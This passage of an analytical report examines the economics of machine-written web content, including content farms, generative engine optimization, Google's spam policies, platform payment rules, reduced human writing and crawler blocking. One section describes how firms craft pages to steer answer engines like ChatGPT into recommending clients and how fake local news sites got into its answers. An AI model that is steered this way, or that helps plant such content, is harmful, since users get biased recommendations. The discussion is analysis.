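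Ad requests are a poor measure of readers or income. One person who clicks through a 56-slide AutoBait article could trigger 448 requests, and more if the ads refresh every few seconds, as AutoBait's did. At 448 requests per visit, fewer than two million visits would produce all 834 million. Some requests go unfilled and earn nothing. DoubleVerify can count only the sites it has recognised, so better detection would raise the total even if the sites hadn't changed.

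DoubleVerify also found more than five times as many slop sites in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, with four times the traffic, so average traffic per site fell by at least a fifth. Falling traffic would put a publisher with high costs out of business, but a farm needs so few visits per page that it may hardly be affected.

The company has a commercial interest in these numbers because it sells AI SlopStopper, which steers advertisers away from such sites. It promotes the product in its account of AutoBait. The exposed prompts are good evidence of how that network worked, but the growth figures depend on a classification that outsiders can't check.

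NewsGuard (2026), which rates news sites, counts publishers instead of ads. By March 2026 it had identified 3,006 "AI content farms", more than double the number a year earlier, and was finding another 300 to 500 a month. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, NewsGuard's running list by Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, includes only sites that publish a substantial amount of machine text without much human oversight, look like ordinary news sites, and do not clearly disclose how they produce their articles. Pangram's detector flags candidates, and NewsGuard's analysts remove the false positives.

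NewsGuard sells its list to advertisers, so it too benefits when the problem looks large. Even so, 3,006 is probably a large undercount. According to Jordaan (2026), *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, Manach had found more than 15,000 sites in French alone by July 2026, most of them run by fewer than 300 operators. His definition is looser, because it includes sites only partly machine-written. Both lists also grow as the people compiling them search harder. NewsGuard announced its rate of 300 to 500 a month alongside a new automated detection system, which may account for some of the increase.

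### Writing for answer engines

Some publishers don't need visits at all. NewsGuard links 358 of its sites to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation, which profits if people believe its stories, wherever they read them. Companies can now benefit in a similar way through generative engine optimization (GEO), the writing of pages so that answer engines cite them or repeat what they contain. If ChatGPT recommends a roofing company, the company may win a customer who never opened the page behind the recommendation. The break-even rule then has an extra term:

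visits × revenue per visit + mentions × value per mention > cost of the page

Suppose a roofer makes $2,000 on a job, and one in 5,000 people who see the firm recommended hires it. Each mention is worth 40 cents, forty times as much as a visit to an ad-funded page. If pages cost five cents each to produce, they break even when one in eight produces a mention. A $200 article needs 500 mentions to break even, compared with 20,000 visits if it is funded by ads. The 500 mentions seem far easier to get, so GEO can pay for human writing too.

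Machine text has the advantage when a company wants to match hundreds of questions, because hiring a writer for each one is usually too expensive. Wen and colleagues divide GEO into getting a page retrieved and getting the engine to favour the product once it reads the page. For retrieval, GEO firms have a language model generate many versions of what a customer might ask, such as "best office chair" and "chair for back pain", and then write text to match each one. They place the text on the client's own site and on outside platforms that answer engines often cite, such as Reddit. Then they put the questions to the engines repeatedly and adjust the text according to which brands and pages appear.

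The marketing company First Page Sage has about 70 pages designed to persuade AI systems that it is the best in various industries, according to *GEO Is the New SEO* (Kapelke, 2025). When asked for the best search marketing agency for cybersecurity, ChatGPT consistently put First Page Sage near the top and cited one of the company's pages. The citation shows that ChatGPT used the page, but the company might have ranked highly without it.

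There is little independent evidence on how often GEO works. Wen and colleagues compared five academic studies. All five assumed the doctored text was already among the pages the engine would consider, and only one tested live answer engines. GEO firms measure results on live systems, but they sell the service they are measuring.

A publisher may need only one search engine or chatbot to reach readers. Before the 2026 midterm elections, sites of unknown origin posed as local news outlets and promoted Democratic candidates in key House races. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported that ChatGPT used these sites in its answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them. If Google alone demotes such a site, its owner can still reach voters through ChatGPT.

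Flynn and Fischer connect the growth in slop sites to GEO, but ad requests can't establish that link. A page sends an ad request when a browser loads it, so a page that an answer engine reads and summarises may never appear in the advertising data. GEO also gives some publishers a reason to welcome AI crawlers that send them no readers, because these publishers want answer engines to repeat their claims.

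## What platform rules forbid and what followed

A search engine or social platform can make machine text less profitable by removing a page from its results, ranking it lower, or cutting off the advertising or creator payments it earns (demonetization). Google uses all three, but its search rules do not forbid machine text as such.

### What each penalty costs a publisher

Removal and lower ranking reduce the number of visits in the publisher's break-even rule, while demonetization reduces the revenue per visit. The invented content farm spent $200 on 4,000 machine-written pages and earned $400 from 40,000 visits. For this example, we assume that search supplied four-fifths of those visits.

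| Penalty | Visits | Revenue per visit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40,000 | 1 cent | $200 profit |
| Lower ranking that halves search visits | 24,000 | 1 cent | $40 profit |
| Removal from search | 8,000 | 1 cent | $120 loss |
| Demonetization, with replacement ads at half the price | 40,000 | 0.5 cents | Breaks even |
| Demonetization, with no replacement | 40,000 | 0 | $200 loss |

A farm this cheap to run can survive a large fall in rank. Demonetization doesn't affect a plumber whose site carries no ads, but the plumber could lose customers if the site disappeared from search.

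How quickly a platform acts also matters, because the farm has already paid for its pages by then. The unedited articles in SE Ranking's experiment received 57% of their 16-month clicks in the first two and a half months. A later penalty takes away less than half the income and works mainly by discouraging the next batch of pages.

### Google's rule on scaled content

*Explaining Scaled Content Abuse* (Rijo, 2026) traces how Google's earlier rule on automated content changed. In April 2022, Google narrowed its ban on automatically generated content to material intended to manipulate rankings. That month, Google's John Mueller said that machine learning output still counted as automatically generated and broke the guidelines. In February 2023, after ChatGPT's release, Google published guidance accepting appropriate uses of AI.

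The current rule dates from 5 March 2024. Google defines scaled content abuse as generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than help users. Google says the content is typically unoriginal and of little value, "no matter how it's created". Its examples include AI-generated pages that add nothing for users, scraped text that a program has reworded or translated, and text stitched together from other sites. Another example is setting up several sites to hide the scale of the output, which could describe the 18 recipe and lifestyle sites that shared one AdSense account.

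In *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024), Google explained that it had widened the old rule because it isn't always clear whether low-quality text came purely from automation. It said that using AI is spam if the main purpose is to manipulate rankings. On the same day, it banned expired domain abuse, which means buying an old domain and using its reputation to rank pages of little value. On paper, this prevents a farm whose new sites have no links from relying on an old domain's reputation instead.

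According to Rijo, Google has never published a page count or publishing rate above which a site breaks the rule. A published limit would let content farms stay just under it, but without one, outsiders can't check whether Google applies the rule consistently.

Google enforces its spam policies partly through SpamBrain, a machine learning system that demotes pages without telling their owners. Human reviewers can also impose a manual action, a penalty that comes with a written notice and a right of appeal. Google's publisher rules forbid Google-served ads on pages that break the spam policies, and since December 2024 Google Ads has refused ads that lead to sites removed from Search by manual action. A manual action that removes a site from Search can therefore deprive its publisher of search visitors, Google ad income and the ability to advertise the site through Google Ads. The effect on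 income is limited, since He and colleagues found AdSense on only about one in six machine-dominated sites.

In May 2026 Google extended its spam policies to AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational search, according to PPC Land's *Google's third spam update of 2026 hits every language and region* (2026). The change affects the "mentions" term in the break-even rule, because a site that breaks the policies can now lose its place in Google's machine-written answers as well. The day it extended the policies, Google (2026) also published advice for site owners who want to appear in those answers, recommending "valuable, unique, non-commodity content".

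### What Google tells its quality raters

Google's quality raters are people who score web pages so that the company can evaluate its ranking systems. Their scores don't directly change any page's rank, but Google's instructions to them show what kinds of pages it wants its software to rank highly.

In the September 2025 edition of the guidelines, Google (2025) tells raters to give the Lowest score to sites that consist of mass-produced pages with no original content or added value. Raters should do so even if they can't tell whether AI wrote the pages, as long as they strongly suspect scaled content abuse after looking at several of them. A single page also gets the Lowest score if nearly all of it is copied, reworded or machine-generated with little to no effort, originality or added value.

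AI use alone doesn't determine a page's rating. The same tools can produce high-quality or low-quality work, and Google instructs raters to judge effort and usefulness. One example rated Lowest is an article about the praying mantis that starts discussing "praying mollusks" and includes the claim that no snakes are poisonous. Google thinks a machine probably wrote the article and nobody edited it, but bases the rating on the errors.

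Google's public advice is similar. It tells site owners that generative AI can be particularly useful for researching a topic and adding structure to original content, and suggests they consider explaining how they produced automatically generated text. Labels are compulsory only in some places, such as on AI-generated product titles and descriptions in Google's Merchant Center, so dataset builders can't rely on them to find machine-written text among ordinary articles.

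### Why well-edited machine text passes

Suppose a heating firm has a language model draft 40 articles, and a technician corrects each one and adds prices and photographs from recent jobs. The site is small, the articles are useful, and the firm hopes readers will hire it. The scaled content policy does not apply, although a model wrote most of the words. If a dataset builder collects the articles, the corpus gains 40 pages of mostly machine-written text. The facts are better than a content farm's, but much of the phrasing may be the same.

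Google is trying to make search useful, so it has no reason to exclude pages like these. Its rule wasn't designed to keep the web human-written, and even if every site complied, most of the web could still be machine-written.

The rule is also hard to apply to publishers who intend to manipulate rankings. A search engine can't observe a publisher's purpose and has to infer it from signs such as thousands of similar pages, nonsense passages or text that matches other sites. Google advises its raters to look for reworded text by searching for sentences from the page, comparing the page with established sources such as Wikipedia, and watching for leftover phrases like "As an AI language model". But an editor can easily delete a leftover phrase, and a model can reword a page so that no sentence matches its source. Montti (2026) reported in *Google Research Shows How AI Spam Can Be Detected* that,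 according to Google's research, filters that judge only a page's content may no longer be enough.

A rule that forces real editing could still reduce the flow of machine text without banning any of it, because editing costs money. If a content farm pays an editor $5 for each of its 4,000 pages, its costs rise from $200 to $20,200, and it needs about two million visits to break even instead of 20,000. The rule loses that effect if a second language model can do enough of the editing for another five cents a page.

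### What Google claimed in 2024 and what outsiders saw

When Google announced the policy in March 2024, it expected its changes to cut low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 40%. In April it updated *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) to report a 45% reduction. It did not publish the data behind either figure.

A 45% fall is hard to interpret without a starting level. It could mean that the low-quality share of results dropped from 10% to 5.5%, or from 2% to 1.1%. The figure also includes human-written pages. The fall can't be credited to the scaled content policy alone, because Google released a core update (a broad change to its ranking systems) and a spam update on the same day. Practical Ecommerce, a trade publication for online sellers, reported that many sites with too much AI-generated or poor-quality text also received manual actions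 around the same time.

Originality.ai's tracker shows no lasting drop in machine text, which made up a slightly larger share of top-twenty results in September 2024 than in late March, during the rollout. This doesn't contradict Google's claim, because replacing ten bad pages, five of them machine-written, with ten better pages in the same mix would improve quality without changing the machine share. But this series has no reading from just before the changes, so it can't show whether the share fell at the start of March.

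The new policy does not explain every collapse in traffic. In late 2023 a marketer boasted of using AI to publish about 1,800 articles for the startup Causal, on topics taken from a competitor's site. Figures that Rijo cites show Causal's traffic falling 69%, from about 610,000 visits in early October to 190,000 by mid-December, well before the policy existed. Google's older systems may have demoted the site, or its rankings may have fallen for some other reason.

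### Spam updates in 2025 and 2026

Google's spam systems run continuously, and the company announces a "spam update" when it makes a notable improvement to them. The August 2025 update took 27 days to roll out. PPC Land notes that the search analytics company SISTRIX found rankings moved less than they normally do from day to day. Ten of SE Ranking's twenty machine-written sites gained impressions during that update, so spam updates don't demote all unedited machine text, even on sites with few other merits.

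The August 2026 spam update began on 18 August and took two days and 16 hours, according to Google's update log. The release notice, *August 2026 spam update* (2026), said only that the update applied worldwide, in all languages, and might take a few days. Google named no targets and announced no new policy. *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (Montti, 2026) described reports that the update had caught mass-generated text.

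The most detailed outside account is GSQi's *Google’s August 2026 Spam Update* (2026), by a search consultant who examined four unnamed sites that fell sharply:

- A site on a sensitive subject lost its rankings for more than 200,000 queries. It had filled templates with data to make pages for many countries, and the remaining text appeared to be machine-written.
- A shop built automatically from Amazon listings lost more than 14,000 queries. A detector gave the text at the bottom of its pages a 97% or higher probability of being machine-written.
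- A product information site with 1.5 million indexed pages fell across all its sections, including some with genuine contributions from users. About 85% of its indexed pages came from templates.
- A site with more than 250,000 pages in what the consultant calls a risky niche declined for nearly 25,000 queries. Its links sent visitors on to an even riskier site.

These cases fit the written policy well, since all four sites had huge numbers of pages or little original material. They are weak evidence about machine text, because the consultant reports it on only two of the sites, and both had other faults that Google forbids.

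The sites were also chosen because their search traffic had fallen. If 5% of sites lose half their search traffic in any given fortnight for ordinary reasons, then among 20,000 sites with machine text, 1,000 would do so during an update even if the update had no effect, and a consultant could easily find four of them. To measure the update's effect, someone would have to choose the sites beforehand and compare those using machine text with human-written sites of similar size, age and subject. If the machine-written sites lost 20% of their impressions and the others lost 5%, the update might account for the 15-point difference.

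PPC Land reports that fabricated stories about company earnings were still appearing in Google Finance 19 days after the June 2026 update finished. This is one failure in one product, so it doesn't show what share of spam the update missed overall.

Google warns that a penalised site may need to follow its rules for months before its rankings recover. That delay gives an established business a strong reason to avoid a penalty, but it may encourage a content farm to abandon the domain and start another instead of improving its pages.

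### Google Discover

At an event in Zurich on 4 December 2026, Google described new measures against "AI slop" in Discover, its feed of suggested articles, where machine-written French news sites had found large audiences. *Google Discover Combats AI Slop With Search Signals* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduces the slides, which show that Discover now uses signals from Search that "precisely target" such content. A year earlier, Google had described Discover as only minimally aligned with Search ranking. Schwartz suspects that many ranking signals don't suit Discover because its articles are so new.

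Another slide shows an "eligibility gate", where Google filters out articles that break its policies and articles it finds to be low-quality after checking their experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust. *Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover* (Southern, 2026) describes the same two filters. An article that fails can't appear in the Discover feed, even if it still ranks in ordinary search.

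According to the slides, user complaints and negative reactions to items in the feed fell "substantially" after the change, but Google gave no figures. Complaints could have fallen because Discover showed less machine text, because the machine text became harder to recognise, or because users grew tired of reporting it. A better test would use Médiamétrie's panel in France, which measured the audience of 251 partly or wholly machine-written sites in October 2025. If the gate works, those sites should now have far fewer visitors from Discover. The test would also need to include new sites by the same publishers, since these could have replaced the old ones.

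### Platforms that pay writers

A platform that pays creators directly can stop paying for some of their work without taking it down. Medium, a blogging platform, shares subscription income with people who write stories for its paying members. In May 2024 it barred machine-written stories from that scheme, though writers could still use AI as an aid. Unlike Google's rule, Medium's depends on whether a person or a machine wrote a story, so Medium has to identify machine-written text.

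YouTube's rule is closer to Google's. In July 2025 it renamed its policy on "repetitious content" to "inauthentic content" and clarified that mass-produced videos can't earn advertising money. Creators can still earn money from original videos they make with AI. The policy matters for text data because developers can train language models on video transcripts, including those of videos with machine-written scripts.

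In the same month, Meta announced that Facebook accounts that repeatedly reused other people's work would lose access to its payment schemes for a time and reach fewer people. It said it had acted against about 500,000 accounts for spam or fake engagement in the first half of 2025 and removed about 10 million profiles that impersonated well-known creators. Neither total measures machine text, since impersonators can use copied posts and many original machine-written posts could come from an account that impersonates no one.

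In September 2023, Amazon instead limited volume, capping new titles at three a day for people who publish their own books through Kindle Direct Publishing. It also began requiring them to tell the company about machine-written text. The cap slows down a publisher who relies on rare successes, though it doesn't change the revenue or cost of a title. If one title in 500 sells well, a publisher with one account needs about 167 days on average to produce one. Opening more accounts would shorten the wait, so the cap works only if Amazon can link accounts to their owners.

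### Medium, Quora and Reddit

If payment attracts machine text, platforms that pay should have more of it. In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provide a rough comparison using about 2.4 million English posts from Medium, the question-and-answer site Quora and the discussion site Reddit. They trained a detector on human posts from before 2022 and on machine text from 12 language models. The training data included human posts that a model had polished, so the results count AI-edited text as well as machine text.

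| | Medium | Quora | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts analysed | 1,170,821 articles | 245,131 answers | 982,440 comments |
| Flagged in January 2022 | 1.77% | 2.06% | 1.31% |
| Highest monthly figure | 37.03% | 38.95% (August 2023) | 2.95% |
| Flagged at the end of the study | 37.03% (October 2024) | about 20% (October 2024) | 2.45% (July 2024) |
| False positive rate | 1.82% | 1.36% | 1.70% |

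These figures are the machine-written shares of new text on each platform. Medium's share rose quickly until mid-2023 and then slowly. Quora's rose just as fast but later fell to about half of its peak. Reddit's barely changed, and after correction for false positives it was only about 1% at the end of the study.

Detector error can't plausibly explain a gap this large. If 37% of Reddit's text had been machine-written, as on Medium, the detector would have caught only about 4% of it, yet the detector was 98.4% accurate on Reddit test material. The gap also appears in word counts, where words that language models favour, such as "crucial" and "significant", became more common on Medium and Quora but not on Reddit.

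Still, the test may overstate the detector's accuracy. Sun and colleagues asked models for clear, well-structured answers, but a Reddit user might ask for two sloppy sentences. When the researchers left social media posts out of the detector's training data, accuracy on Reddit fell to 63.1%, which suggests the detector can be less accurate on kinds of text it wasn't trained on.

*Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) used a different detector and also found little machine text on Reddit. In nine million long comments from 51 communities between 2022 and 2024, machine text was marginal overall and peaked at 8.46% in one month on a forum for teenagers. The study counted a comment as machine text only if the detector put the probability at 99% or higher, so it probably missed a good deal.

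Topic explains part of the variation within each site but little of the gap between sites. On Medium, articles about technology and software development had the highest shares of machine-written text, but the share rose quickly in all nine topics that Sun and colleagues followed. On Reddit, even the science question forum r/askscience reached only 6.33% in its highest month.

The type of text probably matters more. A language model can save someone hours on a Medium article but only seconds on a short Reddit comment. Length alone doesn't explain the difference, because La Cava and colleagues found little machine text even among comments of at least 250 tokens. A long comment may be a personal story or one side of an argument, and people have less reason to use a machine to write those than to write a how-to article. The share of machine text in r/politics never exceeded 1.28%.

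Sun and colleagues favour moderation as the explanation for Reddit. They suggest that its communities have their own jargon and vote down text that sounds too fluent. They didn't test this, and the evidence on voting doesn't support it. La Cava and colleagues found that machine comments on Reddit received about as many net upvotes as human ones, and in a few cases more. Volunteer moderators may instead delete machine comments before researchers can collect them, which would lower the measured share even if just as many people posted them.

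Payment fits the broad pattern. Medium paid writers throughout the study and Quora shared subscription income with some writers, while Reddit paid almost nobody for comments until it began a small scheme in September 2023. Low readership wouldn't necessarily deter a paid writer. On Medium, articles that the detector classed as machine text received about 60% as many likes as human ones by authors with similar follower counts. If income follows likes, a machine-assisted article pays more per hour if it takes less than 60% as long to write as a human-written one.

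Payment explains the trend over time less well. Medium stopped paying for machine-written stories in May 2024, yet the share of articles flagged as machine-written reached a new high of 37.03% that October. Some of those articles may have been human drafts polished by a model, which Medium allowed. Medium may have failed to detect others, and Sun and colleagues found that only 0.81% of authors disclosed using AI. Many people also write on Medium to promote a business or a career, and losing a small payment wouldn't stop them.

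Quora's fall is even harder to attribute to payment, because Sun and colleagues have no data on what its writers earned. They suggest that answers from Poe, Quora's own chatbot service, caused a temporary surge, but they didn't test that either.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of money because it covers only three platforms, which also differ in moderation and type of text. Researchers could isolate it with Medium's own records by following authors who published both paid and unpaid stories and comparing the machine-written share of each before and after May 2024. If people were posting machine-written stories for the money, that share should have fallen among the paid stories and stayed about the same among the unpaid ones. If it stayed level in both, either money was not the main motive or Medium wasn't catching enough stories for the rule to matter.

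### Penalised pages stay online

Google tells site owners to exclude spam pages from Search but doesn't require them to delete the pages. Owners can exclude a page by adding a "noindex" tag to its code, an instruction to search engines not to list it. Anyone with a link can still open the page, and so can crawlers that gather training data, unless the owner blocks those crawlers separately.

A ranking penalty may still make a site less likely to be collected over time by reducing the number of links to it, which affect its quota at Common Crawl. This effect is slow and doesn't reach copies the crawler has already made. If a farm deletes its whole site after a penalty, the pages remain in earlier Common Crawl snapshots, and dataset builders can still use them.

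Demonetization can make a page easier to copy. Medium shows non-members only the opening of a paywalled story. When it removes a machine-written story from the paywall but leaves it online, the author stops earning from it, and both people and crawlers can read the full text for free.

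## Whether human writers publish less or close their sites to crawlers

The machine-written share of training data can grow just because there is less human text to collect. If a web gains 50 human and 50 machine pages a year and the human pages fall to 30, the machine share of new pages rises from 50% to 62.5%. A crawler that loses access to 20 of the 50 human pages collects the same mix, even if people write as much as before. There is strong evidence that AI summaries reduce visits to websites, and many news sites now tell AI crawlers to stay out. There is much less evidence that people have stopped writing, except on the programming site Stack Overflow.

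### How many clicks AI summaries take

Google has shown AI Overviews above its ordinary results by default in the United States since May 2024. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a randomized experiment that measured their effect on clicks, in which 1,065 American adults kept a browser extension installed for two weeks. The extension removed the overviews for one group and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another group saw Google as usual.

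Google's overviews appeared on about 41% of searches. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026), an account of the revised results by an advocate for publishers, reports that overviews cut clicks to websites on those searches from 0.62 to 0.37 per search, or 40%. Links inside the overviews supplied only about 7% of the outbound clicks on those searches. Participants were randomly assigned to see overviews or have them hidden, so differences between types of search can't explain the fall. The two groups also clicked about equally often on searches that triggered no overview. If those searches also produce about 0.62 clicks each, overviews remove about a sixth of all clicks from Google to websites. The participants were active users of Chrome on desktop computers, so the loss on phones could differ.

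Three other studies used existing records. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) followed the browsing of 900 American adults. Law's *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%* (2026) analysed click rates for Ahrefs. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) compared language editions of Wikipedia.

| Study | Data | Comparison | Fall |
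|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Sen | 1,065 users, January and February 2026 | Overviews shown or hidden at random | 40% of clicks per search with an overview |
| Pew Research Center | 68,879 searches, March 2025 | Searches with and without a summary | 47% (clicks on 8% of visits instead of 15%) |
| Law | 300,000 search terms, December 2023 and December 2025 | Terms with and without overviews, before and after launch | 58% for the first result, 19% for the tenth |
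| Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan | About 500,000 articles, December 2023 to December 2024 | English articles and their German or French versions | About 5% of all search visits |

Part of the gap in clicks that Pew found may come from the kinds of searches that trigger summaries. Google showed a summary for 60% of searches that began with a question word, and someone who asks when the next full moon is may not click on anything, with or without a summary. Pew also identified which searches triggered summaries by repeating them in April, so some users may have seen a different page in March. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), a later paper with the same figures, states that the data can't support causal claims.

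The Ahrefs figure depends on a forecast. For terms that now trigger an overview, the share of appearances that led to a click on the top result fell from 7.3% to 1.6% in two years. For informational terms without overviews, it fell from 7.6% to 3.9%. Law assumed that both groups would have declined in proportion if Google had never introduced overviews. That gives a forecast of 3.7% for the first group, and the actual 1.6% is 58% lower. Most of the first group's fall, about 3.5 of 5.7 percentage points, therefore matches the decline for terms without overviews. The forecast would be wrong if Google tends to show overviews for terms on which clicks would have fallen faster anyway.

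The Wikipedia estimate can be reproduced from the study's averages. Monthly search visits to the English articles fell by 15.7% between the five months before the American launch and the eight months from May. Visits to the German versions fell by 10.8%, although Google had not yet made overviews standard in Germany. The effect of the overviews is the ratio of the two:

(1 − 0.157) / (1 − 0.108) ≈ 0.945, a fall of about 5.5%

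Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers accounted for the entire effect, they made about 14% fewer search visits, which is close to the one-sixth drop implied by the experiment. Some other countries also received AI Overviews during 2024, so the American figure is probably lower. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the study's use of referral counts.

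Reid (2025), Google's head of Search, gave the company's general reply in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, writing that total clicks to websites were "relatively stable" from year to year and that slightly more of them were "quality clicks", where the user doesn't quickly return to Google. Reid published no figures. The total could be stable if people search more, since 20% more searches would make up for a loss of one click in six. But in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, reported in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, people searched just as often without overviews. The experiment also found no difference in how long visitors stayed on a site or how often they left at once. Two weeks may be too short to detect a gradual change in search habits, so the experiment doesn't rule out Reid's explanation for the total.

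People who write explanations are more exposed to AI overviews than shops are. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recorded when overviews appeared and what they cited across 11,500 queries in December 2025. Overviews appeared for 51.5% of a representative set of real searches, 94.6% of complex questions taken from a Reddit forum, and 17.4% of shopping keywords. The study didn't measure visits to sites.

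The overviews also drew on less popular sites than ordinary search results did. The first source cited belonged to one of the thousand most popular domains for 40.0% of queries, compared with 52.7% for the first ordinary result. Grossman and colleagues didn't test whether people or machines wrote the cited pages. But Visokay and colleagues found more machine text on less central sites, so drawing on less popular sites could raise the proportion of machine-written text in what answer engines use.

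### Whether people write less

Losing visits matters most for text that is expensive to produce. If each visit earns one cent, an article that costs $200 needs 20,000 visits to break even, while a page that costs five cents needs only five. The $200 article would fall short if it lost 40% of its 25,000 visits. Publishers under this pressure could write less, use more machine-written text or find another source of income.

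Large news publishers had not cut back noticeably by mid-2024. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) combined traffic data with archived pages and job advertisements, and found no faster growth in text and no fall in editorial hiring relative to other jobs. Interactive elements on the publishers' pages increased by 68% relative to retail sites. Charts, images and video may keep readers, but they add little for a language model to train on. The main analysis ends in May 2024, when AI Overviews launched, so it can't show how publishers responded to the loss of search clicks.

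Activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% relative to similar forums within six months of ChatGPT's release, according to *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024). The other forums were Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful. Experienced and inexperienced users cut back by similar amounts, and the quality of the remaining posts, measured by votes, did not change significantly. ChatGPT therefore doesn't seem to have removed only the weakest questions.

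By the end of 2025, people were asking only a few thousand questions a month on Stack Overflow, compared with roughly 100,000 just before ChatGPT's release. The site had been shrinking for years before that, so AI can't explain the whole decline. A programmer who solves a problem in a private chat leaves no public page. The company that runs the chatbot may be able to train on the conversation, but other dataset builders never see it.

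The evidence from Wikipedia is more about readers than writers. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by about 8% from the same months of 2024. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe another team's study of popular, recently created articles, which found that articles similar to ChatGPT's output lost more readers than the others after ChatGPT's release. The evidence that people also edited those articles less was weaker. Fewer readers could eventually mean fewer volunteers, but the fall in page views doesn't show that this has happened.

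According to Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, one study found more comments and commenters in Reddit communities after exposure to AI Overviews. Google's overviews often cite Reddit, and the two companies have a data-sharing agreement. A link to a Reddit discussion can bring in people who have something to add, whereas a complete answer from a chatbot removes a reason to ask on Stack Overflow.

Nobody has made a good count of new human-written pages across the web. The nearest figure comes from He and Govindan, who found that after ChatGPT's release, the number of newly archived pages fell by 30% at sites that appeared in Bing's results and weren't dominated by machine text. Those sites may have published less, but the Internet Archive may also have captured a smaller share of what they published.

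### When writers stay in the contest

In *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2024) modelled whether human creators can survive competition with generative AI. They adapted the Tullock contest, in which each competitor's share of a prize grows with its share of the total effort. They concluded that human and AI creators can coexist in a stable equilibrium, in which no creator gains by changing strategy alone.

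A much simpler contest shows when writers would stay. Suppose ten writers compete with a machine for $1,000 of advertising income, which goes to each in proportion to articles published. A writer who publishes x articles at a cost of $10 each makes a profit of:

$1,000 × x / (all human articles + all machine articles) − $10 × x

Without a machine, each writer does best by publishing nine articles if the others do the same. If the machine publishes 50, each writer cuts back to about 4.5. If it publishes 100, they all stop, because even a first article would earn less than it costs.

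If the machine depends on fresh human text, human output does not fall to zero, because the machine's output shrinks whenever the writers' does. If the machine can publish only one article for every human one, total human output falls from 90 articles to 45. If it can publish nine for every human one, nine human articles remain.

Human writers and AI models can coexist only if the models get worse as people publish less. This is plausible for news, because a model can't report an event that nobody has written about. It is much less plausible for advice on descaling a kettle, because a model can keep using what people wrote years ago.

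Taitler and Ben-Porat (2024), in *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI*, modelled users choosing between a forum like Stack Overflow, which becomes more useful as more people take part, and a chatbot, which grows more out of date until its owner pays to retrain it. The owner picks the retraining dates that bring in the most revenue. Taitler and Ben-Porat proved that every user can end up worse off than if the chatbot didn't exist.

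Suppose, using invented numbers, that the forum is worth 10 points to each user when everyone takes part and 5 when half do, and that the chatbot is worth 6. Once half the users have tried the chatbot, the rest do better by following them, and everyone gets 6 points instead of 10. No user can restore the forum by going back alone. The title refers to a paradox in traffic theory, in which a new road can make every driver's journey longer.

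Both models leave out search rankings, crawler blocking, payments for training data and readers' loyalty to particular authors. There is some evidence of such loyalty. Medium's readers, for instance, gave fewer likes to machine-written articles than to human-written ones by authors with similar followings. A newsletter writer with 2,000 paying subscribers can largely ignore how many machine-written articles compete for search traffic. But subscription income often depends on a paywall, which also keeps crawlers out. Loyal readers may therefore keep people writing without that writing reaching public datasets.

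### Which sites turn AI crawlers away

A site can refuse crawlers through robots.txt, a public file that lists which programs may fetch which pages. Compliance is voluntary. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024) audited 14,000 sites whose text went into well-known training datasets. Within a year, robots.txt restrictions grew to cover at least 5% of all the text in C4, a dataset built from Common Crawl, and at least 28% of the text from C4's most important, actively maintained sites.

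The size of the tilt towards machine text depends on the difference in blocking rates. If m is the machine share before blocking, b the share of machine pages that crawlers can't collect, and h the same share for human pages, then:

machine share after blocking = m(1 − b) / [m(1 − b) + (1 − m)(1 − h)]

The closest available figures come from *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025), which compares 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, as classified by the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check. In May 2025, 48.3% of the reputable sites with a robots.txt file blocked Common Crawl's crawler, compared with 3.1% of the misinformation sites. In September 2023, the figures were 4.8% and 1.0%.

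Suppose a web has 60 human-written pages and 40 machine-written pages, and that human pages are blocked at the news sites' rate and machine pages at the misinformation sites' rate. A crawler could then collect about 31 human pages and 39 machine pages, so the machine share would rise from 40% to 56%. But most human pages aren't on news sites. If only a tenth of human pages were blocked at the news sites' rate, and all other pages at the misinformation sites' rate, the machine share would rise to just 41%. Blocking could therefore greatly change the mix of news text that crawlers collect while hardly changing the mix they collect from the web as a whole.

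No audit has yet compared blocking by content farms with blocking by human-written sites. Misinformation sites are an imperfect substitute for content farms, since people write plenty of misinformation and a content farm's advice may be correct. To test this directly, researchers could start with He and colleagues' list of machine-dominated sites and compare their robots.txt files with those of human-written sites of similar age and size. They would also need sites found by other means, because the list comes from Common Crawl, which has no pages from sites that have always blocked it.

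The gap between reputable and misinformation sites in their robots.txt files may also overstate the gap in access, because a server can refuse a crawler that its robots.txt file permits. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested home pages under the name of Anthropic's crawler ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused. This gap may be much smaller than the one in robots.txt files because both groups use the same security services. For another crawler name, Anthropic-AI, the rates were 18.0% and 10.2%.

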